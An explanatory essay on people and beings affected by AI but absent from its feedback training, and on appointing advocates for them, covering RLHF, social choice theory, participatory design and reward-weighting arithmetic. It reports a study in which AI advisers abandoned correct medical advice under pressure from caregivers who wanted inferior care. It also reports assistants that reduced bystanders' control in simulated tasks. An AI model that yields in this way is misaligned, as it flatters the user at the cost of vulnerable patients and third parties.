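# Advocates for people who are affected by AI but not consulted in its training

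## Who is missing from AI feedback, and what is an advocate?

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgments. Paid workers compare a model's answers, users click a thumb up or a thumb down, and the company uses these judgments to adjust the model. Many other people receive a letter the model drafted, or live with a decision it recommended, without ever judging its answers. Some cannot judge them because they are infants, animals or not yet born. An *absent party* is a person, group or other being that a model's outputs affect but whose judgment nobody collects in training it. One proposal is to appoint an *advocate* for such a party, who would argue or judge on its behalf while others decide how the model should behave. Courts do something similar when they appoint a guardian to speak for a child in a custody case.

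### How human judgments train a model

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often didn't do what the user wanted, and hired about 40 contractors.

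The contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The model then produced several answers to the same request, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. Anyone who compares or scores outputs in this way is a *rater*. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 requests to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a rater would prefer and express the prediction as a score. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human judged the answers in this step, so a consideration that never influenced a rater has no obvious way to affect the score.

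The raters also had less freedom than the word "preference" suggests. OpenAI's researchers wrote instructions for the raters and settled edge cases with them in a shared chat room. The company paid for only one opinion on most comparisons, although two raters agreed with each other just 73 per cent of the time. Raters as a group do seem to hold enormous power over how an AI behaves, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says, but a single rater paid to follow someone else's instructions has rather little.

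Developers have since added a good deal to the recipe but kept its core. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback still plays a central part, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on it.

The main addition is a written statement of principles. Anthropic's is a "constitution" for its model Claude, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses it to compose training conversations and rank possible responses. The model therefore does work that a human rater would otherwise do. OpenAI reorganised its comparable document, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates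 Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Both companies write these texts themselves, though Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude to comment on its constitution.

### One letter, and who had a say in it

Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant to write to a tenant, saying that the rent will go up in March and the damp won't be fixed until summer. The landlord wants the message to be firm enough to end the discussion. The assistant drafts it, the landlord sends it, and the tenant reads it.

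Months earlier, a rater may have compared two answers to a request much like the landlord's, one curt and effective and the other suggesting that the landlord offer a date for the repair. The rater would have had to decide which answer served the request better. Ouyang and colleagues note that their raters could not see the setting in which a customer would use an answer, so such a rater could not know whether a real tenant existed. Customers wrote the requests, so landlords' problems entered the training data in landlords' words. Once the letter has gone out, the landlord can click a thumbs up, but the tenant has no way to rate it.

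OpenAI's researchers acknowledged the gap in 2022. They counted the population "who may be directly or indirectly affected" among the stakeholders, and wrote that their customers did not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone affected by them.

Letters like this are common. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found users who asked for ready-to-send personal messages and apparently sent them word for word. They also found conversations in which the assistant called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic". They were concerned with harm to the users, and found severe forms of it in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the ones the researchers flagged as risky got higher approval than average. A company that trained on those ratings would reinforce the pattern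 without any ratings from the people being discussed.

Written principles do somewhat better, at least in theory. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should follow and on whose behalf it acts, from third parties, who give no instructions but whose interests should carry weight. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side "without representing their interests". When helping the landlord with the letter, Claude should therefore not deceive the tenant, but it need not argue for an earlier repair. That is a sensible rule for a single letter, since arguing the tenant's case would serve the landlord poorly.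 But it leaves open who speaks for tenants when the company decides what "considerate" means, and an advocate might take on that role.

An assistant can also harm an outsider when nobody has asked it to do anything unpleasant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small simulated grid worlds in which an assistant moves boxes to help one user while a bystander pursues a goal nearby. They trained the assistant to increase the user's control, measured by how much information the user's actions carry about what happens next. Then they compared the bystander's control with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. Across their test conditions, the bystander had less control with the trained assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds. Much of this depended on the assistant's objective, since changing it changed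 the share greatly even when the layout stayed the same. Grid worlds are much simpler than housing, and these bystanders never adapt or complain, but Yang and colleagues give a familiar example of the same mechanism, in which a scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager until the rest of the team struggles to meet.

### Four reasons for being absent

Parties drop out of feedback for different reasons, and the reason largely decides what anyone could do about it.

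Some people are missing from AI feedback only because nobody asked them. Tenants, for example, are easy to find and can explain what is wrong with a letter, so a developer could hire fifty of them as raters. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar suggestion, that raters from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text disproportionately affects that group. Asking such people directly is usually better than relying on an advocate, though a housing lawyer may notice things in a letter that a tenant would miss.

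Others are too scattered to find. If thousands of landlords take the same assistant's advice on the highest rent they can charge, people looking for a flat in those towns may all pay a little more. No list of these people exists, and few of them would learn that a model had affected their rent. A random sample of the public would include some of them, but they would not know which of their interests was at stake, so somebody would have to work that out for them.

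Small children and some patients are easy to find but cannot judge the matter for themselves. In the tenant's flat, they might include the two-year-old who sleeps in the damp bedroom or a grandmother with advanced dementia. Capacity comes in degrees, and a ten-year-old can say a good deal about where she wants to live. The grandmother may have made her wishes plain while she still could.

Animals and future people cannot be asked what they want. A tenant's cat shows by its behaviour what it likes and avoids, but no one can observe the people who will live in the building in 2090, or check an advocate's claims about them against their own answers before the decision takes effect.

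### What preference utilitarianism demands

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of all the beings it affects, with equally strong preferences counting equally. Under this view, a toddler's and a cat's preferences about being in a cold, wet room count whether or not anyone can write them down.

The view is related to a well-known 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites. If society's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights, and utilitarians add that they should be equal.

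RLHF also gives weights to people's preferences, although nobody chooses those weights deliberately. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same effect on people's welfare as drawing one rater at random for each request and following that rater's choice. The proof assumes a simplified model of preferences and the same mix of requests in training and in use. Whoever recruits the raters therefore decides whose preferences count, and by how much. A tenant outside the pool gets a weight of zero, which is the one weight that a preference utilitarian cannot give to someone the decision affects.

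A decent rater marks down a cruel letter, which is probably part of why assistants are as civil to third parties as they are. But the tenant's interests count only to the extent that raters happen to think of tenants and guess correctly what they want. Raters think even less often of the toddler and the people of 2090.

Including everyone in the pool would not protect everyone either. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the choices of 2,387 real raters of chatbot answers to calculate that some participants would do worse under a model trained on pooled choices than under one choosing at random. This was true even of the model with the highest total welfare. Under utilitarian inclusion, a party can be counted and still lose. Someone who believes that tenants have rights against landlords would want more than inclusion, but would presumably start from the same complaint about who is missing.

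### The CareDistance study

The best direct evidence on how models behave when the user is not the person affected comes from medicine. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) introduced CareDistance, a set of 450 cases, with 150 each from eldercare, paediatrics and veterinary care. A language model wrote the cases from clinical guidelines and professional reference works. Each case contains a description of the patient, a question, a course of care that the source supports, and an inferior alternative.

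A simulated caregiver (an adult child, a parent or a pet owner) then asked an AI adviser the question and kept talking for up to five turns. The researchers used 13 versions of the caregiver and kept the medical facts the same. In three versions, the caregiver stated no preference, wanted the inferior care, or wanted the right care. The other ten were five personas, such as a frightened caregiver or one who stressed practical constraints, each with and without the preference for inferior care. Another model judged the advice. Among the cases in which an adviser answered a neutral question appropriately, the main measure is how many had received inappropriate advice by the fifth turn.

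| Adviser | Appropriate first answer to a neutral question | Inappropriate by turn five, no stated preference | Inappropriate by turn five, caregiver wants inferior care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

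The advisers mostly gave the right answer at first and then abandoned it. Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate rose from 7.1 per cent at the first reply to 42.0 per cent after one follow-up. Persistence alone does not explain this, because caregivers who kept asking for the right care got results close to the neutral ones. When caregivers preferred the inferior care, the judge rated between 78 and 91 per cent of the failures as potentially causing moderate or severe harm. Severe ratings were most common in veterinary care, where the patient is least able to object.

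The AI advisers gave way to users about as much when the user would be harmed as when someone else would. In 112 of the eldercare cases, the old person could plausibly have asked for advice directly, so the researchers had either the patient or the patient's adult child make the same request for inferior care. Failures rose by 35.4 percentage points when the patient asked and by 33.4 when the child did, a difference well within chance. Deferring to a competent patient can at least look like respect for her choice, but her child has no such claim to deference. Under American Medical Association guidance cited by Mishra and colleagues, surrogates should look to the patient's known wishes or best interests, though which should prevail is disputed. In conversations with caregivers who wanted inferior care, the advisers seldom looked for either. They asked about the patient's preferences, or suggested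 checking them, in 12.6 per cent of the replies where they first failed and in 17.5 per cent of the final replies where they maintained the standard of care.

The caregivers were simulated and told to persist, so the rates do not show how often this happens in real clinics. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of the eldercare and paediatric conversations. On matched cases, they found that failures rose by 20.0 and 16.7 points under the inferior preference, while the automatic judge recorded a rise of 46.7. The increase looks real but may well be smaller than the judge's figure. The study also did not establish what caused the behaviour, so the link to what raters reward is plausible but unproven.

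Instructing the model to put appropriate care for the patient first helped a little. In the paediatric cases that combined a persona with an inferior preference, the instruction lowered the failure rate from 40.1 to 32.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 56.7 to 42.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, so most of the failures remained.

### Advocates, trustees, delegates and proxies

Whether the existing raters could do an advocate's job, if the company told them to keep tenants in mind, depends on what a rater is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may provide evidence about the facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their verdict binds the designers because of whom the raters represent. In Coyne's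 view, a lone rater has no authority merely by holding the job; authority requires a random or representative selection of raters, and probably also the company's consent to be bound. An advocate fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because advocates are partisan by design and so aren't a sample of the public. The advocate supplies evidence if the company only has to listen, but if the company has to comply, somebody must have given the advocate the right to speak.

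An advocate is someone appointed to argue or judge on behalf of an absent party in a decision that others make. For example, an AI developer might appoint a housing lawyer to speak for tenants when its staff decide how the assistant should write letters for landlords.

She could act as a trustee or as a delegate. A trustee acts on her own judgment of what is good for the people she represents. As a trustee, the lawyer would mark down a letter offering tenants cash to leave early, although many of them would take the money. A delegate carries out the stated wishes of the people she represents. As a delegate, the lawyer would insist that every letter give the notice period because a tenants' union voted for it. Nobody can be a delegate for the cat or for the people of 2090, because they have stated no wishes.

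A proxy is anyone or anything that stands in for a party in a process, whether or not its task is to argue for that party. For example, a developer might prompt a chatbot to score letters the way a tenant would. The chatbot is then a proxy for tenants, but the developer may still have no one whose job is to take the tenants' side.

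## Who has proposed advocates for AI, and what is done now?

Nobody seems to have published a full plan for bringing advocates into the training of an AI model. The idea appears in a footnote by scholars of voting, in a few lines of a blog post about animals and, in a different form, in recent proposals for officials who would take complaints about AI. AI design projects already use stand-ins for absent people fairly often, but these stand-ins seldom have the job of arguing on anyone's behalf.

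### Sampling, electing and delegating

The footnote is in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that followed a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. The paper applies social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It starts with everyone an AI system will affect. A developer usually can't ask all of them, so it needs a smaller group. The developer could draw a sample that resembles the whole population, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do. The affected people could instead elect representatives by proportional voting, or each could delegate their say to someone they trust, who may delegate it again (liquid democracy).

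Delegation would suit the tenant who received the landlord's letter. If she has no time to rate letters, she could let a housing lawyer give feedback for her. The lawyer would then speak for actual tenants who had chosen to be represented. An election would need a list of voters, and nobody has a list of the people who will be looking for a flat next year. The toddler and the cat can neither vote nor delegate. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge this in the footnote, which says that small children and animals might need "dedicated others" to represent them. They don't explain who would appoint these others, what they should argue for, or how much their feedback should count.

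An advocate's influence would depend partly on how votes are counted. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known counting rules produce three different winners. Under one rule, the winner beats the runner-up by 12 votes to 11, so adding two advocates could reverse the result. Under another rule, the option they favour might have won without them.

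### Speaking for animals and ecosystems

Animal advocates have come closer to a practical proposal. In *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI*, a blog post from around the end of 2023, an animal advocacy worker suggests that companies tell the contractors who rate AI outputs to choose the ones least harmful to animals. Every rater would then be a part-time proxy for animals, so the company would not have to appoint a separate advocate.

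The same writer also considers public consultations, such as the one Anthropic held with the Collective Intelligence Project to draw up a second constitution. The people consulted may not care about animals. Inviting vegans and animal activists would help, but the writer thinks it would not be enough, because their answers would record how much people like to see animals treated well rather than what the treatment is like for the animals. This is a good argument for advocates in general. If a kind rater marks down a cruel letter to a tenant because it upsets her, her score measures her own distress, whereas an advocate would have to estimate the tenant's distress, which may be much greater.

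Some critics say it is undemocratic to represent animals in decisions about AI, because most voters wouldn't choose to and only humans are entitled to a voice. One reply is that animals stand to gain or lose from AI, so people should look for some way to represent them. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how to do it. For example, an advocate with one vote per chicken would outvote all humans, because chickens outnumber people.

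Other animal advocates ask for concern for animals without asking for a representative. In *AI Alignment*, the philosopher Peter Singer and his co-authors argue that developers should give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare, because people should prevent harm to animals when doing so requires little sacrifice. A company could write that into its principles on its own. The animal charity Anima International announced in *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* that it had set up a team to influence the values of AI systems. Because the charity created the team on its own initiative, the team is closer to a lobbyist than to a court-appointed guardian.

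The fullest argument about institutions is that of Morris and Peng, in *Beyond Human Values*, a 2026 essay that draws on six cases. Five are attempts to protect or represent nature, and the sixth is Anthropic's constitution. They conclude that representation of non-human interests lasts under four conditions:

- There is a credible way to find out what the represented party needs.
- Someone has a clear mandate to speak for it and is independent of those whose conduct is at issue, a lesson they take largely from river guardians.
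- Its condition shows up in indicators that decision-makers can't easily ignore.
- Recognising its interests can change a decision, for instance by stopping a pipeline.

Two treaties illustrate the difference. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, scientific panels informed binding amendments, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Convention on Biological Diversity had vaguer targets and no comparable sanctions, and by 2020 its members had fully met none of their twenty targets. Ozone was also the easier problem, because a limited set of chemicals caused most of the damage, and six chosen cases can't really test the principles they suggest.

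For AI, Morris and Peng propose "Reinforcement Learning from Earth Feedback", which would add environmental knowledge to human preferences in training. This knowledge would come from scientific thresholds for the planet's stability, Earth-system models, Indigenous knowledge, databases of products' environmental effects, and sensors. They also want an independent organisation to test whether models mention environmental harms unprompted and whether they discount the interests of other species. They do not include a representative with a mandate to speak for rivers or animals.

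The omission matters because someone has to judge the relative importance of carbon levels, extinctions and fresh water, and they concede that nobody can combine the three into one score without doing so. One reader of the essay also objected that it isn't clear what the Earth wants. A preference utilitarian would say that the Earth wants nothing, but that the fish in a river and the people downstream do want things. On that view, the data could help an advocate for the fish but couldn't replace her.

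### Complaints officers and guardians

Several proposals from 2026 concern ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints against institutions. In March the deputy speaker of Russia's lower house, Boris Chernyshov, suggested a commissioner who would hear complaints about decisions made with AI, as www1.ru (2026) reported. In May a New York City council member, Julie Won, filed a bill for an office that would take complaints from people whom algorithms had wrongly denied housing, jobs or credit, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

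Ireland already has an ombudsman for children, who examines complaints made by children or on their behalf. In *OCO Submission Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Ombudsman for Children's Office asks the government to fund the new powers that the country's AI bill would give to "Article 77 bodies". These are public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the European Union's AI Act lets them demand documents about high-risk AI systems.

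An ombudsman of this kind acts after someone complains, but the tenant may never learn that an AI drafted her letter. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) recommends involving children's rights advocates, disability groups and others earlier, with formal ways for them to shape decisions. But it covers how governments and institutions govern AI, and it doesn't propose a role for these groups when a company collects ratings.

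Appointed advocates have taken part in designing technology at least once. *A System of Care, Not Control* (2026) describes work with guardians ad litem on online-safety tools for young people in the American child-welfare system. Courts appoint these guardians to argue for a child's best interests. Many are volunteers, often teachers, lawyers or retired people. They stay in touch with the children and investigate their circumstances, so they know things that a designer would not. But earlier research in Florida found that they often lacked training about the risks young people face online. A developer that recruited them as raters might find the same gap.

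### Which of Coyne's roles could an advocate fill?

If a developer did appoint the housing lawyer, what it had to do with her opinion would depend on which of Coyne's three roles she had. The roles differ in how binding the rater's verdict is, and each calls for different recruits and different questions.

| Role | Whom the developer should recruit | A typical question | What disagreement means |
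|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Someone has probably made a mistake |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this harmful? | Someone has probably made a mistake |
| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | The community is divided |
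| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | The group has to settle it, for example by majority |

An advocate would be a poor extension of the designers. When OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, it tended to turn down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. A lawyer who kept marking down firm letters that the researchers liked would fail that test, and one who agreed with them often enough to pass would add little. Coyne allows for an exception when a company's designers sincerely want to follow some outside standard, such as what tenants would think. The company should then choose raters who are good at judging that.

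The lawyer is much better suited to giving evidence. She might know that many tenants move out when a letter says "final notice", although the law gives them two more months. Anthropic's researchers took a somewhat similar approach in 2022, when they let the raters they recruited interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement. But Coyne points out that often only people in a given situation can foresee how a decision will hurt them. A tenant, for example, can describe the damp in February better than the lawyer can.

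It is harder for an advocate to have authority. Coyne compares raters who have it to a small legislature, and says that they must first be selected randomly or representatively, and second that the company must consent. The housing lawyer doesn't meet the first condition, however good she is, because she was chosen for her expertise and her loyalty to one side.

It's less clear that the lawyer needs to meet Coyne's first condition, which relies on resemblance. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace two meanings of "representative". A sample is representative when it resembles the population. In politics, the word has also meant someone who stands for others, whether or not she is like them. Coyne also lists consent and democratic representation among the ways people can acquire authority. If a tenants' union elected the lawyer,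 she would have that kind of authority over matters the union had entrusted to her. A court's appointment gives a child's guardian legal standing, and the guardian doesn't need to resemble the child. Neither resemblance nor election is available for the cat and the people of 2090, so an advocate's authority would have to come from a law or from the company's own promise.

The company's consent is a separate requirement, and it can be genuine even though the company sets up the whole process. Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone, and a developer could do the same. But if it picks the lawyer, coaches her with worked examples and overrules her when she disagrees, it can't claim that she has authority. Coyne warns that a developer might advertise its raters as independent while keeping control, and so appear to shift responsibility for harm onto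 them. A developer could easily do this by announcing that "the tenants' advocate approved the model".

He also thinks that evidence can't settle every question. How firm a landlord's letter may be, for example, depends partly on questions about which reasonable people disagree, and he would leave those to the designers or to a body with authority. So the lawyer would normally give evidence and argue for one side, and someone else would decide, as jurors do in court.

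### What the developers do

No major developer appears to have appointed advocates for absent parties in training. Companies publish little about whom they hire as raters, so such advocates could exist without outsiders knowing, but a company that had appointed them would have good reason to announce it. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its constitution, and OpenAI's Model Spec now includes care for the people affected. These steps differ from appointing advocates because the experts may not represent any particular group, and OpenAI still decides what care for those people requires.

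Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, developed a method that advocates could have contributed to. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, they trained a chatbot called Sparrow with 23 short rules, such as a ban on threatening statements, and asked raters about each rule separately. They wrote the rules after consulting published research and experts, including an in-house lawyer on legal, financial and medical advice. They said a main purpose of the rules was to let users and affected groups contribute, but they left that to future work. A tenants' advocate could have proposed a rule against implying that a tenant must leave sooner than the law requires. Advocates would have faced some competition to get their rules included, because the researchers assumed that one person could keep only a handful of rules in mind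 and used at most five at once in their own evaluations.

Anthropic's public consultation went further in a different way, by letting outsiders choose the principles. Coyne treats this kind of exercise as a mixture of evidence and authority. It includes members of the public who would otherwise have had no say, but they speak only for themselves, so a toddler is still unrepresented.

### Stand-ins in participatory projects

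Smaller AI projects have used stand-ins for affected people for years. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) found 80 computing and AI conference papers whose authors had involved stakeholders in designing a system. They recorded who took part, why and how, and what participants could influence. Twelve of the 23 authors they invited to an interview agreed.

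In 74 of the 80 projects, the leaders chose the participants. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only 8 let them influence the AI model itself, such as its objective or the threshold for a decision. No project let them conclude that AI was the wrong solution. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 asked only once.

Many teams also used proxies, of three kinds:

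- *Human stand-ins* knew the absent group or resembled it. Teachers played children in the design of a robot, and actors played patients to help a team explore what caregivers need. One interviewee recruited colleagues at a technology company who shared the users' background.
- *Go-betweens* were specialists in user research who met the participants and reported to the engineers. One interviewee remarked that these specialists talked to the participants a lot while he or she hardly got to.
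- *Algorithmic proxies* were models trained on people's choices, which then voted for them, a job that researchers now also give to language models, as *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes.

Delgado and colleagues cite ten papers as examples of human stand-ins, so the practice was common but far from universal. The teachers come closest to advocates, although they had to imagine what children would say and were not asked to take the children's side. The researchers doubt that one teacher can speak for other teachers, let alone for pupils. They also worry that go-betweens will pass on some people's views and lose others, and that models will go out of date. In one project on allocating resources, participants' priorities changed while the team was still recording them.

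"Diverse Voices" panels, a method from the University of Washington, are a more deliberate form of the same thing. Organisers gather a few people who belong to an under-represented group or work with it, and ask them to criticise a draft document on technology policy before its release. A developer could fairly easily use such a panel on a draft constitution. The method is meant to be quick and cheap, and Delgado and colleagues cite its inventors when they use the phrase "discount" participation. A panel can notice where a draft overlooks wheelchair users, but it is less likely to change the project's purpose, which is already assumed in the draft.

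### The Allegheny screening tool

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scores a family's risk when someone calls its child-welfare hotline to report suspected maltreatment. The county presented its preparations, which included an outside ethical review, as a model of responsible practice. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied 22 documents about this tool and two police-surveillance programmes to see whose views the documents recorded.

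The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project. An evaluation listed the outside stakeholders as the welfare department's own staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The documents don't list the families the tool would score as participants, and mention them only as data.

Affected families who worked with other researchers objected to the whole idea of the tool, saying it treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no trace in the official documents of anyone raising, considering or rejecting this as a point about the design. The ethical reviewers mainly asked whether the predictions were accurate. Advocacy groups were among those consulted, so having advocates somewhere in the process evidently isn't enough, or at least it wasn't enough to get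 this objection written down.

Some parents may have attended meetings that the county recorded badly. Still, it was possible to ask parents. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, note that research on child-welfare algorithms often involves affected parents, and they cite a study in which parents helped the researchers better understand how an algorithm was likely to fail.

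Oakland, California, gave outsiders a stronger position by requiring its city council to consider a recommendation from a Privacy Advisory Commission before approving new surveillance technology. The council doesn't have to follow the recommendation. The commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to hand over documents the commission requested.

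### A cheap substitute for asking people?

The main objection to advocates is that companies would use them to avoid asking the people concerned. Consulting one housing lawyer, for example, costs less than consulting fifty tenants and is easier to schedule. Once the company has hired her, it can say that tenants have a voice and refer complaining tenants to her.

Delgado and colleagues' interviews suggest that this fear is reasonable. Researchers described deadlines, budgets and managers who wanted measurable results. One admitted that the team had started with people who were easy to contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit. Another defended two hours of participation as better than none. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token exercise can take the place of a serious one. Allegheny's meetings may be an example, since the county could cite them as evidence that it had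 listened.

The objection that advocates could replace direct consultation fails for parties who cannot be consulted, such as animals and future people. If the developer refuses them an advocate, they depend on whatever the existing raters happen to think of. However, a bad advocate could still keep out a better one.

The reply is easy to apply too broadly, however. Children can often say what they think even when they can't legally make decisions. One social welfare researcher nonetheless told Delgado and colleagues that children had no agency in a project because the law does not let them decide. The young people in *A System of Care, Not Control* were old enough to have online lives, but what the researchers call "ethical and logistical barriers" kept them out of design work. Such barriers may justify asking a guardian as well, and sometimes first, but they don't show that a fifteen-year-old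 has nothing to add.

The objection is largely right for tenants, because a developer can find them. If the developer also hires the lawyer, her first task could be to ask some tenants the question.

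## How would an advocate's judgment change a model?

Suppose the housing lawyer has talked to some tenants and knows what they dislike about landlords' letters. The developer could use her knowledge in training in five ways. It could count her among the raters, train a separate reward model on her ratings, set a limit on harm to tenants that no other goal may override, show her arguments to the ordinary raters, or let her draft and audit the written principles. She would say much the same thing in each case, but the effect on the model and her opportunities to exaggerate would vary greatly.

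### Advocates among the raters

The simplest method is to give advocates some of the comparisons to judge. Like any other rater, an advocate chooses between two outputs, and one reward model is fitted to everybody's choices.

Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences in value into probabilities. If u(A) and u(B) are what two outputs are worth to a rater, the rater picks A with probability

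P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If outputs A and B have equal value, the probability of choosing A is one half. Each unit of value A has over B multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 2.7.

Suppose output A is a letter that ends the discussion about the damp, and output B is a letter that promises a date for the repair. A is worth 2 units more than B to the user and 5 units less to the tenant. If only users rate the letters, they choose A with probability 0.88. If an advocate judges as the tenant would, that probability is 0.007. If advocates make 5 per cent of the comparisons, the share of comparisons that favour A is 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.007, or about 0.84.

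The advocates have narrowed the gap in reward between the two letters from 2 to about 1.6. The model's choice then depends on how hard the developer trains on the reward. In the simplified setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model picks A about as often as the pool of raters did. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead describe training as a search for the highest average reward among models that stay close to the original one. If the developer lets the model move far from the original, the advocates will have made almost no difference, because A still has the higher reward and the model will pick it almost every time.

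Advocates need about 44 per cent of the comparisons to bring A's share down to one half. A developer is unlikely to give tenants' advocates 44 per cent of all its ratings, but it might give them that share of the ratings for letters to tenants. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this kind of targeting can reproduce any weighting of the raters' preferences, if the developer records who made each comparison and sets the raters' weights separately for each request. With equal weights on every request, the same raters can produce at most one model.

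It takes fewer advocates to change the majority verdict when raters are closely divided. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out highly inconsistent raters, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Quite a few verdicts evidently depend on who the raters are. But a developer that filters raters for agreement, as OpenAI did when it recruited them, could filter out the advocates.

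### A reward model of their own

A vote doesn't show how much the outcome matters to the voter. The advocate for a tenant who may lose her home casts one vote, and so does a user who slightly prefers a shorter letter. A pooled reward model represents a single person, whom Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user". They calculate how badly real users can fare when a developer trains a model for this mythical one.

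In this analysis, everyone's utilities lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and a number β measures how sharply choices follow utilities. If each user makes a single comparison, any training method will in the worst case fall short of the best achievable average welfare by a factor of about β/2. When β is 10, people in that case would get about a fifth of the welfare they could have had. For RLHF, the worst-case factor can grow exponentially with β. Typical losses may be far smaller, but these worst cases show that the missing information matters.

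A developer could keep the advocates' ratings apart and train a second reward model on them. What comes out is a separate score for the tenant's interests, which the developer can add to the users' score with whatever weight it chooses. This is a weighted sum of utilities:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

If the tenant has weight w and the user has weight 1 − w, the two letters tie when 2(1 − w) = 5w, or when w is about 29 per cent. The tenant needs less weight than under pooling because the sum includes how much she loses.

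Coyne recommends a similar separation, with different raters and procedures for different dimensions of an answer. Harm to third parties would be a natural dimension. Research on hate speech provides an early precedent. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) were concerned that majority voting on offensive posts hides the opinion of the group under attack. They trained one model to predict which group a post targets and another to predict how particular people would rate it. Together, the two models predicted the targeted group's average rating with an error of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model that was given no information about the raters.

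The model was weaker at finding the right groups. In 100 posts that the researchers labelled by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58 per cent of the time and at least some of them 81 per cent. Absent parties will often be harder to spot, since a letter about rent may not mention the toddler in the damp bedroom. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that predicted ratings are no substitute for recruiting members of the group.

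A separate reward model also makes it hard to measure how much a party loses, because the Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses. An advocate whose party loses 5 units under A would pick A about once in 150 comparisons, and one whose party loses 10 would pick it about once in 22,000. No realistic set of ratings could distinguish the two. A careful rater will also appear to have stronger preferences than a careless one with the same interests. So a developer who wants to know whether the tenant loses 5 or 10 has to ask the advocate for a number and decide whether to believe it.

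### When the advocate exaggerates

Now suppose the advocate reports a loss of 10 when the tenant really loses 5. The table shows what share of the weight, or of the raters, advocates need before the developer's rule stops favouring A.

| How the developer combines judgments | Reported loss of 5 | Reported loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of utilities | 29% | 17% |
| Pooled comparisons | 44% | 43% |
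| Median of the reported utilities | 50% | 50% |

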